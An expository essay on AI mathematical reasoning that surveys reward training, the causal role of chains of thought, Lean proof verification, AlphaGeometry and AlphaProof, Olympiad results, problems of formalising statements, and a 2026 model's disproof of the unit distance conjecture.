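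The result doesn't carry over well to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied Karan and Du's method to their own base model and got 73.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 71.1% for standard sampling and 84.4% for reward training. On the AIME, the method brought no consistent gain, and more answers became repetitive or ended without a result. Sharpening also doesn't use any information about which answers are correct. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.4, raising both to the fourth power increases Sydney's share to about 84%. Rewarding correct answers would increase Canberra's share instead. So sharpening can explain a good part of what rewards do where the model's most probable answers are usually right, but much less where they are usually wrong.

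### Looking for the moment of insight

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly during training. In one answer, about an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's researchers called it an aha moment for them as well. But the model then started over by squaring both sides again, and the published extract ends before the model reaches an answer.

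d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured how often such changes of direction occur and whether they help. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They tested copies saved at many points during training and collected more than a million chains of thought. GPT-4o then marked the chains in which a model dropped one strategy for another. It found such shifts in 6.3% of them.

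The smallest model was right in 2.6% of answers with a shift and 16.4% of answers without one. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. In a fairer comparison, between attempts at the same problem, a shift lowered the chance of a right mathematics answer by about eight percentage points and made no clear difference to crosswords. Shifts did not become helpful later in training or when the model was uncertain.

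d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also had a stricter definition of an aha moment. The model had to have failed at the problem at every earlier stage, rarely shifted strategy on it before, and now succeed more often in attempts with a shift than it did overall. Fewer than 2% of the samples qualified.

A model may change course because its reasoning is already going wrong, so a low success rate after a shift doesn't prove that the shift lowered accuracy. For this reason, the researchers also ran the smallest model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about the same share of the right ones became wrong. Accuracy improved because there were twice as many wrong answers to begin with. At those rates, a model that was right more than half the time would do worse after reconsidering,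 as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiments on self-correction.

This is good evidence that "wait" is not a sign of insight in small models. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's accuracy rose by 62 points in training, while the smallest model in this paper gained four points in mathematics. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many of DeepSeek-R1's answers contain shifts, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

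Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the value of writing "wait" depends on timing. Their trained model wrote the word nearly six times per answer, while the base model hardly ever did. But when the software forced the base model to write it at fixed points, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Pausing helps before a mistake, but at an arbitrary point it interrupts reasoning that may have been going well. Most of the useful changes the researchers found were to ordinary words.

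### Right answers with idle working

Training that checks only the final answer does not directly reward a model for using its working. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether trained models use it. They cut the working off at different points and measured how probable the model's final answer was at each one. If the answer was as probable before the working as after it, the working made no difference. They also removed the answer from the working and gave the rest to another model, with and without the question. If that model reached the same answer both times, the working was clear enough to follow without the question.

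Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task, including geometry and rearranging tables of numbers. During training, the model's written working came to influence its answers less on 19 of the tasks and became less clear on 17. On the tasks where both influence and clarity ended up low, training the model to answer without any working gave similar or better accuracy. The model had apparently learned to do these tasks in its layers and kept writing text it didn't need. Influence and clarity both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

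These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem. The push towards sound working is proportional to $\alpha-\beta$, which is how much sound working raises the chance of a right answer. When the model can answer just as well without sound working, both are close to zero. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on a few good worked examples before the reward training. The other was to add rewards for influential and clear working, which improved both qualities without reducing accuracy.

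### Rewards for predicting text

Correct answers are scarce compared with text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a way around this that uses ordinary documents as a supply of questions with answers. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes out some reasoning and then predicts the next token. It earns a reward if its prediction matches the document. This combines the goal of pretraining with the method of reinforcement learning, which is to sample several attempts and strengthen the successful ones.

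Two later proposals change what the model has to get right. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the answer key is the next segment of the text instead of a single token. *RLP* (2025) rewards a piece of reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction:

$$r=\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text so far, reasoning})-\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text so far})$$

If reasoning about Australian cities raises the probability of Canberra from 0.67 to 0.90, and the document continues with Canberra, the reward is about 0.30. Reasoning that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. The model gets partial credit for every useful thought, whereas a check on final answers gives none until the whole answer is right.

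All three methods make it harder to separate text prediction from training on rewards. Nobody has to write or label the correct answers, because the documents supply them. But as in pretraining, the model scores best by predicting what the document says, even where the document is wrong.

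## Proof checkers, solvers and planners outside the network

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs using the rules of logic instead of documents, so it can reject a flawed proof even if every textbook repeats it. Such tools are the best argument for building reasoning from engineered parts, because nobody has to trust, or even understand, whatever wrote the proof.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

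Lean treats every mathematical statement as a *type*, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a tiny example: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A proof of this is a function that takes a pair, consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the same two proofs in the opposite order:

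$$(h_P,h_Q)\mapsto(h_Q,h_P)$$

A small program called the kernel then checks the types. The result must be a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and $h_Q$ and $h_P$ are those proofs, in that order. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the kernel would have found a proof of P where a proof of Q was required and rejected the function. It checks a long proof the same way, piece by piece.

Mathematicians seldom write these objects by hand. They use *tactics*, short commands that each try to build part of the object, and language models can write tactics too. Lecture notes from MIT describe tactics, automation and model-written code as "untrusted search", because only the kernel has to be right. A bad tactic wastes time but can't make the kernel accept a false proof.

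Lean therefore removes the limit that imperfect judges put on the gains from repeated attempts. The remaining loopholes are few and easy to look for. An author can write the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but software can list every placeholder and axiom a theorem depends on. The kernel could also contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

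### A proof that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

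The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof to avoid any malicious code in the original files. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public record of further checks kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. The five central theorems depend only on three standard axioms, and an independent rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical proof file of more than 61 billion bytes.

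None of these checks would matter if the 17 million lines proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel can't detect that, because it has no access to what people meant. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary library that defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. Lean would correctly accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumed "IsPrime" covered all primes would wrongly conclude that this is also true of 2 and 3.

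In this case, people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement. Readers therefore have to trust a short statement, the definitions behind it and the checkers, but they don't have to read the rest.

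So a general model can produce a proof of the highest importance, and a small engineered program can verify it. Lean did not come up with the argument and cannot explain it, though its error messages presumably helped Claude correct the code. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Until somebody does, mathematicians can rely on the result but will find it hard to use the ideas elsewhere.

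### AlphaGeometry: who has the idea?

It is hard to say what each part contributed to the Riemann proof. For AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, the developers measured it. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, joined a language model to a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. Suppose the task is to prove that if two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, are equal, then so are the angles at B and C. The system works in a loop:

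1. The engine derives every fact it can from the given ones. Here it runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and writes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra point. BD now equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Their sides match, so their angles at B and C match too.
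4. If the engine had still been stuck, the model would have proposed another construction.

Deduction alone can't supply the second step, because the rules apply only to points already in the diagram, and one could add infinitely many others.

The model learned to make constructions from computer-generated text. The developers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. The software moved these points from the problem into the proof, where they served as examples of constructions. This produced 100 million theorems, about nine million of them with constructions, and the developers trained an ordinary next-token predictor on them.

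The developers then compared several systems on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

In AlphaGeometry, the engine did the routine deduction, and the predictor proposed auxiliary constructions, such as new points, when the engine got stuck. The predictor did this better than rules that experts had written for the purpose, although people who want engineered reasoning usually expect the predictor to supply fluency and the designed parts to supply the thinking. But the constructions were useless without the engine. When GPT-4, a general model that had read far more mathematics, proposed them instead, the engine solved only one more problem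 than it did alone. AlphaGeometry's predictor did better because it was trained on a huge number of relevant examples, which the engine generated.

The system was also narrow. Its language could express only 75% of the Olympiad geometry problems the developers considered, even after they excluded combinatorial ones, and people had to translate each problem into that language.

### AlphaProof at the Olympiad

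AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, divides the work similarly but uses Lean, which can express far more of mathematics. Its network, which has 3 billion weights, takes the facts and goals at some point in a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that look shortest.

AlphaProof also began with text prediction. Its developers pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. The next stage, reinforcement learning, required far more formal problems than people had written, so the developers used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many bad translations did no harm, because AlphaProof could learn just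 as well from proving or disproving a statement nobody had intended.

For the hardest problems, the software generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions and trains the network on those before returning to the original. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, search alone solved 43.7%, using an average of 12 hours of processor time per problem. The extra training raised this to 58.3% but took 500 days of processor time per problem.

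At the 2024 Olympiad, experts first translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. After two to three days of training on each, AlphaProof then proved three of the problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. The two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Both problems they failed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

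### What the next two Olympiads changed

A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with both the problems and the proofs in ordinary language. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team of three says it chose not to use Lean because it wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. The team relied on much longer reasoning, many parallel attempts, and reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify. On the sixth problem, after a great deal of computation, the model wrote that it had no answer.

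In July 2026 two Chinese systems scored the maximum of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that one was dots-note-3.0, from the social media company RedNote. The other was Huawei's Celia. An investor announced the same score for four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those four, while the Olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese systems.

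These results are weak evidence against engineered parts because the comparison is far from controlled. The problems were different each year, the general models were newer and probably much larger than AlphaProof's network, and OpenAI has not published its methods in detail. OpenAI's result does show that a reward-trained model can find Olympiad proofs without using a formal checker.

AlphaProof did worst in combinatorics, where it solved 20% of past Olympiad problems, compared with about three quarters in number theory. The problem that OpenAI's model failed to solve in 2025 was also in combinatorics. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, thinks such problems need leaps of insight, while models do better with many small steps. AlphaProof's perfect checker evidently didn't help it make those leaps. A checker can only reject proposals, so a person or program still has to make good ones. By 2026,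 general models were doing so on every problem in the competition.

The general models' proofs were harder to check. OpenAI hired three former Olympiad medallists to grade every proof, and accepted the result only when all three agreed. Noam Brown, another member of the team and a mathematics graduate, said the proofs were beyond him. Using three expert readers per proof is feasible for five proofs but not for 17 million lines. Brown said it would be wrong to conclude that informal reasoning had overtaken formal verification. He thought general models and formal tools would probably work best together, and the Riemann proof supports his view.

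### Critics, planners and bounded parts

Subbarao Kambhampati, who doubts that language models can plan by themselves, proposed a general design of this kind in 2024, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check hard requirements, for instance by simulating the plan to confirm that each action is possible when its turn comes. Others, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. The software puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again. If a traveller has $1,000 to spend and the proposed trip costs $1,150, the next prompt will include the $150 overspend.

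A *sound* critic never passes a plan that breaks the requirement it checks, so if all the hard critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop meets all the hard requirements. However, the loop may never produce a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one. The critics also check only the requirements that someone wrote down, so a travel plan could stay within the budget and make every connection but go to a different Springfield from the one the traveller meant.

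Gary Marcus makes the broader case that neural networks should recognise patterns and classical programs should plan and reason. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a 2026 experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, who had robots solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Apple used against reasoning models. They compared a hybrid with two models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements:

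| Task | Hybrid with a symbolic planner | Best directly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Such results are to be expected when the rules are known and exact, because a planner that can solve the puzzle with three blocks can solve it with four. They are a good argument for calling a conventional algorithm when one exists, but nobody has such an algorithm for open problems in mathematics or science. Marcus himself grants that the system was purpose-built, and says he would prefer one that could work out for itself what a new situation requires.

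Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) goes much further. It proposes building whole systems from simpler parts that people understand, and keeping careful track of any computation they don't understand, which it calls "Magic". The parts would follow the logic of human thought without copying the brain, so that the system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". One could imagine a planning model that has never seen code and so has to request software by specifying it in plain English. A person could read each request, and a person or another model could fulfil it.

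Conjecture is motivated more by safety than by producing better ideas. It wants systems whose abilities people can predict and limit, and it accepts that this is a slower way to build powerful AI. It also withheld most technical details, so there is little to test. An early reader thought the idea was worth exploring but asked why a system limited to human-level ability would be safer than any other if its owner could remove the limits. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had already conceded in an interview that changing a few variables would probably make such a system superhuman, and that the case for its safety would then fail.

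The proposal also has a problem with insight. AlphaGeometry's engine is bounded and inspectable, but it solved fewer than half the problems until an opaque network started to suggest constructions. Hand-written rules for suggesting constructions closed only part of the gap. Conjecture itself mentions a similar case in its footnotes. The self-taught AlphaZero plays chess much better than Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work. Understandable parts can limit and check what a system does, but at least in these examples, the best ideas came from parts that nobody fully understands.

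### Who writes the formal statement?

A proof checker, solver or planner can only work on a problem written in its own formal language, and mathematicians don't write in proof checkers' languages such as Lean. David Hilbert defined formal proof about a century ago, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article that strictly follows the definition. Their work therefore has to be translated, and language models increasingly do the translation.

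Lean rejects badly formed translations of theorems, but it accepts many that are wrong. In the extreme case, described in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), a model could replace any theorem with the single word "True" and the code would compile. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, *Turing Agent*, on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. One agent translates the statement and compares it with the source. Others break the proof into smaller claims, and must prove in Lean that these together imply the larger one before they start work on them. Using two different language models, the system produced statements that compiled 97% and 99% of the time, but a separate model judged that only 57% and 62% preserved the original meaning.

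Without that engineering, the same two models did worse, reaching 41% and 29% in Claude Code, the best of the alternatives. The engineering mattered much less when the models were given the formal statement and only had to prove it, and one of them did better in Claude Code, with 87% against 83%. The engineering therefore helped most with writing the formal statement, the part of the job that Lean can't check.

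*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports a much better rate. Four experts in optimisation compared 494 translated statements from 20 papers with the originals and found 473 (95.7%) faithful. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different fields and different kinds of reviewer. The experts also checked only statements that the system had already proved, and it could revise a statement while trying to prove it. This probably raised the rate, because a mistranslated theorem is often false, and a failed proof can expose the mistake. Lean had still accepted complete proofs of the 21 unfaithful statements.

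Errors like these are hard to find automatically. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes tests that look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. The tests were right about 45 of the 47 statements they flagged, but they caught at most 8% of the unfaithful ones. Most of the statements they missed were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original text, which only a comparison with that text could reveal.

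In one of Chen and colleagues' own successes, their system proved a different theorem from the one intended. They set out to complete proofs that OpenAI had published in October 2026 without full verification, one of which concerned number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The theorem their system proved is about systems where this never happens, such as the fractions, and its proof relies mainly on a theorem that OpenAI had already formalised. Chen and colleagues say this openly in the paper, but readers could not tell from Lean's approval alone.

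When nobody compares the statements carefully, the results can be much worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a critic who put the accurate share at 0%. The paper also proves that no AI translator can always tell when to translate a statement and when to refuse.

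The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to translate correctly into Lean, because it is short, famous and built from concepts that Mathlib already contained. A research paper usually introduces concepts of its own, so the translator has to write new definitions, and each can be wrong in the way "IsPrime" was. Four experts were needed to review 494 statements for *Paper2Lean*, and OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts.

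## A general model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 a general-purpose language model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, without using a proof checker. It wrote its argument in ordinary mathematical language, and nine mathematicians checked it and published their opinions. OpenAI released the prompt, the model's answer, a summary of its chain of thought and a chart of its success rate. Outsiders therefore know an unusual amount about how the model found the disproof, though they still disagree about how much of it was luck.

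### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours at that distance and every pair involves two points.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. With a spacing of 1/5, a point can have 12 neighbours one unit away: four that lie five steps along its row or column, and eight that lie three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√65, it can have 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A grid of 16 by 16 points has 480 pairs with unit spacing, 976 with a spacing of 1/5 and 912 with a spacing of 1/√65. The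 last figure is lower than the second because more of the neighbours would fall outside the grid. On larger grids, finer spacings can give more pairs.

With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows like

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and he later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the paper that the nine mathematicians wrote about the model's proof, suspect that most experts believed him. Nobody came close to proving it, though. The best upper bound, which dates from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

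### Enlarging the number system

To see how the model beat the grid, we can write each grid point as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes can be factored into them. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from the centre. One choice gives 4 + 7i and another gives 8 − i, which correspond to the two sums of squares from before.

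Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, and so the number of neighbours, but it also multiplies the square of the distance by that prime. Including 17 in the product gives 32 neighbours, but they are 33 grid steps away. Erdős's advantage fades because the grid has to be much bigger to fit these longer distances.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. For example, 17 is a sum of two squares of whole numbers in only one way, 1² + 4², which gives eight neighbours. If coordinates may also include multiples of √2, then 3² + (2√2)² = 17 as well, which brings the total to 16 neighbours. The number doubles because 17 has two pairs of factors in the larger system instead of one.

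Mathematicians call such a system a number field, and its degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, and numbers of the form a + b√2 + ci + di√2 belong to one of degree 4. The model used fields of degree 2f, in which every chosen prime has f pairs of factors, so t primes allow 2^(tf) combinations.

The larger systems have infinitely many numbers in any small disc, so we can't take all the points in a region. But each number has partners, which we get by changing the sign of √2 or its equivalent. The number 7 − 5√2 is about −0.07, while its partner, 7 + 5√2, is about 14. If we keep only the small numbers whose partners are also small, a finite set remains. These numbers form part of a grid in a space with many dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes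 the final arrangement on the plane as the grid's shadow.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the proof. It establishes that, for some constants B and γ that don't depend on f, there are at most $e^{Bf}$ points, and each has on average at least $e^{\gamma f/2}$ neighbours at distance one. Since $n\le e^{Bf}$,

$$\text{average number of neighbours}\;\ge\;e^{\gamma f/2}\;\ge\;n^{\gamma/(2B)}$$

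Doubling f squares both the limit on the number of points and the guaranteed number of neighbours. The exponent therefore stays the same however large the set becomes, which Erdős thought impossible.

The hard part is making γ positive. In these systems a number may factor in more than one way, and not every combination of factors is usable. The number of usable combinations is at least 2^(tf) divided by the *class number*, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The proof therefore requires fields of ever higher degree in which the same primes keep splitting and the class number grows more slowly than 2^(tf). The model's proof takes these from a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964, which guarantees infinite towers of suitable fields, each containing the one before.

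The model didn't calculate the exponent. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. That is still far below the upper bound of 4/3, so nobody knows the true rate of growth.

Even an exponent of 1.014 matters only for enormous sets. If c in Erdős's formula is log 2, which is about right, his grid has more unit distances than Sawin's result guarantees until n has more than 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement, built in a similar way to the new construction, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. A square grid with slightly fewer points has 7,632. Scores on small examples would therefore have led a search like FunSearch back to the grid, and it took an argument to establish that the other construction eventually produces more unit distances.

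### One prompt and a day of disbelief

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or surrounded it with software to search through proof strategies. Staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The prompt, which another AI had written, asked for a proof or a disproof and warned that partial progress wouldn't count.

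Three of the researchers involved said on the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* that two different internal models had produced correct solutions. The setup was much like ordinary ChatGPT, so the model could search the web and run code, although one researcher doubted that it had run any. When it went online, it first looked up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary.

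An AI grading system rated the proof very likely to be correct before any person had looked at it. OpenAI's own mathematicians first told the researchers that it couldn't be right, then spent a day looking for a mistake and didn't find one. The company then asked outside experts, including Daniel Litt, who says it didn't take him long to become convinced.

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. The result shows that a general network can produce research of this quality without a solver, a planner or a proof checker attached. But because OpenAI also trains its reasoning models on rewards, we can't infer from the result what text prediction would achieve alone.

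After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computation. The success rate rose as the model thought for longer, reaching about 50% with the largest budget. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared this increase with what repeated sampling would produce. If doubling the length of the reasoning were only as good as making two independent attempts, a success rate of 10% would rise to 19%, and one of 30% to 51%. The measured rate rose faster, so the model apparently built on its earlier reasoning as it continued, instead of just getting more independent chances to succeed.

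Rybin also estimates that the reasoning behind the published solution cost less than $100 in tokens. He guesses that the full chain of thought was 20 times as long as OpenAI's summary, but even if it were much longer, the cost would be small for an 80-year-old problem.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had good reason to be wary. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, and Bloom pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. He accepts the new result as both surprising and impressive. He thinks people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to do all of the following:

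1. Spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying that it was true.
3. Expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length.
4. Know enough about towers of fields to realise that existing theorems could finish the argument.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real fraction was probably smaller, because specialists in discrete geometry rarely know much about towers of number fields.

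Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto came close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, but he tried only fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that a "very scary dynamic" that takes a long time to work through and often fails. It requires deciding how large the primes and the region should be and how many primes must split, while weighing how much harder each demand makes it to find the fields. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such problems without becoming overwhelmed.

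Will Sawin of Princeton explains why the easier experiments would have been discouraging. If you replace the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field of a suitable kind and let the set of points grow, the main terms of the calculation stay the same and you recover Erdős's bound. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* makes the same point about all fields of bounded degree. Someone who tried degree 4, then 6, then 8 would have seen no improvement and had no reason to expect one from letting the degree grow without bound.

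Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together to look. Litt similarly suspects that specialisation has kept mathematicians from some good work. He notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on lists of problems, while a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Still, he calls the disproof the first autonomous result that he finds exciting in itself.

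These explanations make the discovery less mysterious, but they don't show that it lacked insight. The number theory was all in the literature, but the combination was new to experts, even if it was within their reach. Arul Shankar, also at Toronto, describes the proof as very human and extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out. Quanta Magazine reported in August that related techniques had solved other important problems within days, which supports the claim that the idea was useful.

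Bloom is more reserved about what can be learned from the disproof. In his view, it shows that number theory is more useful in discrete geometry than people had suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### How long a hint would experts need?

When Sébastien Bubeck told Timothy Gowers about the result, Gowers mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky. He says he isn't claiming that this is what happened.

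He then asks how one could measure the difference. In computer science, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gowers and his colleagues at Cambridge have discussed a version for proofs, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Under this measure, a proof's difficulty is roughly the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it.

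Length alone won't do, because an expert without a hint of k bits could try every possible one, and there are $2^k$ of them. Gowers therefore suggests something like

$$2^k+t$$

where t is the time that the experts need to rebuild the proof once they have the hint. A longer hint makes t smaller and the first term larger. If k is 10 and t is 1,000, the two terms are about equal. If k is 30, the first term is over a billion and t hardly matters. A proof that needs a short hint is therefore one that a patient search could find, while a few dozen more bits would put it out of reach of blind trial and error.

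Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints that gives the most useful ones the shortest codes, "look for a counterexample" could be 0 and "look for a proof" 1, so the hint would take one bit. But it gives more than one bit of information to someone who believes the conjecture. A message that you expected with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, which is 4.3 bits if q is 5% and 6.6 bits if q is 1%. Someone who thinks a counterexample has a 1% chance of existing, and divides their time accordingly, will spend one hour in a hundred looking for one. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

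The model needed less help with this step. Its prompt presented proof and disproof as equally acceptable, and Shankar reports that the model spent most of its chain of thought on constructing counterexamples. This focus may reflect good judgment or just a habit of trying constructions, but either way it removed the obstacle that had stopped most people.

A second hint would be to generalise the best known construction. This is such common advice that its code would be very short, and Gowers thinks it would take a mathematician a good way into the proof. Sawin suggested a third hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Even with these hints, finishing the proof wouldn't quite be an exercise. Gowers guesses that the complete hint would be fairly short, and shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem,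 which used several surprising ideas. He says he is speculating wildly, since nobody has worked out the codes.

Gowers has some indirect support. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. Ma came close to applying Gowers's idea directly, with a weaker model in place of the expert.

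Since experts would need only a short hint, luck could have been enough, but the model's success rate is a better measure of how much luck it had. When half of its long attempts succeed, choosing among finished attempts accounts for only about one bit of the search. Any remaining search happened inside the chain of thought, where the model had to choose which ideas to abandon.

### The case for an accident

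*A Discovery by Accident?*, by the blogger vzocca, makes the most complete argument that the disproof was luck. It accepts that the proof is correct and historic, and disputes only what the proof shows about the model. In vzocca's view, a language model recombines fragments of its training text by statistical association, and nothing inside it represents whether the result is true. Vzocca argues that the model performs the same operation when it assigns Einstein's birthday to George Washington, which we call a hallucination, and when it joins three techniques from number theory and the combination happens to work, which we call a discovery. On this view, the model deserves no credit for the proof because it couldn't aim at truth.

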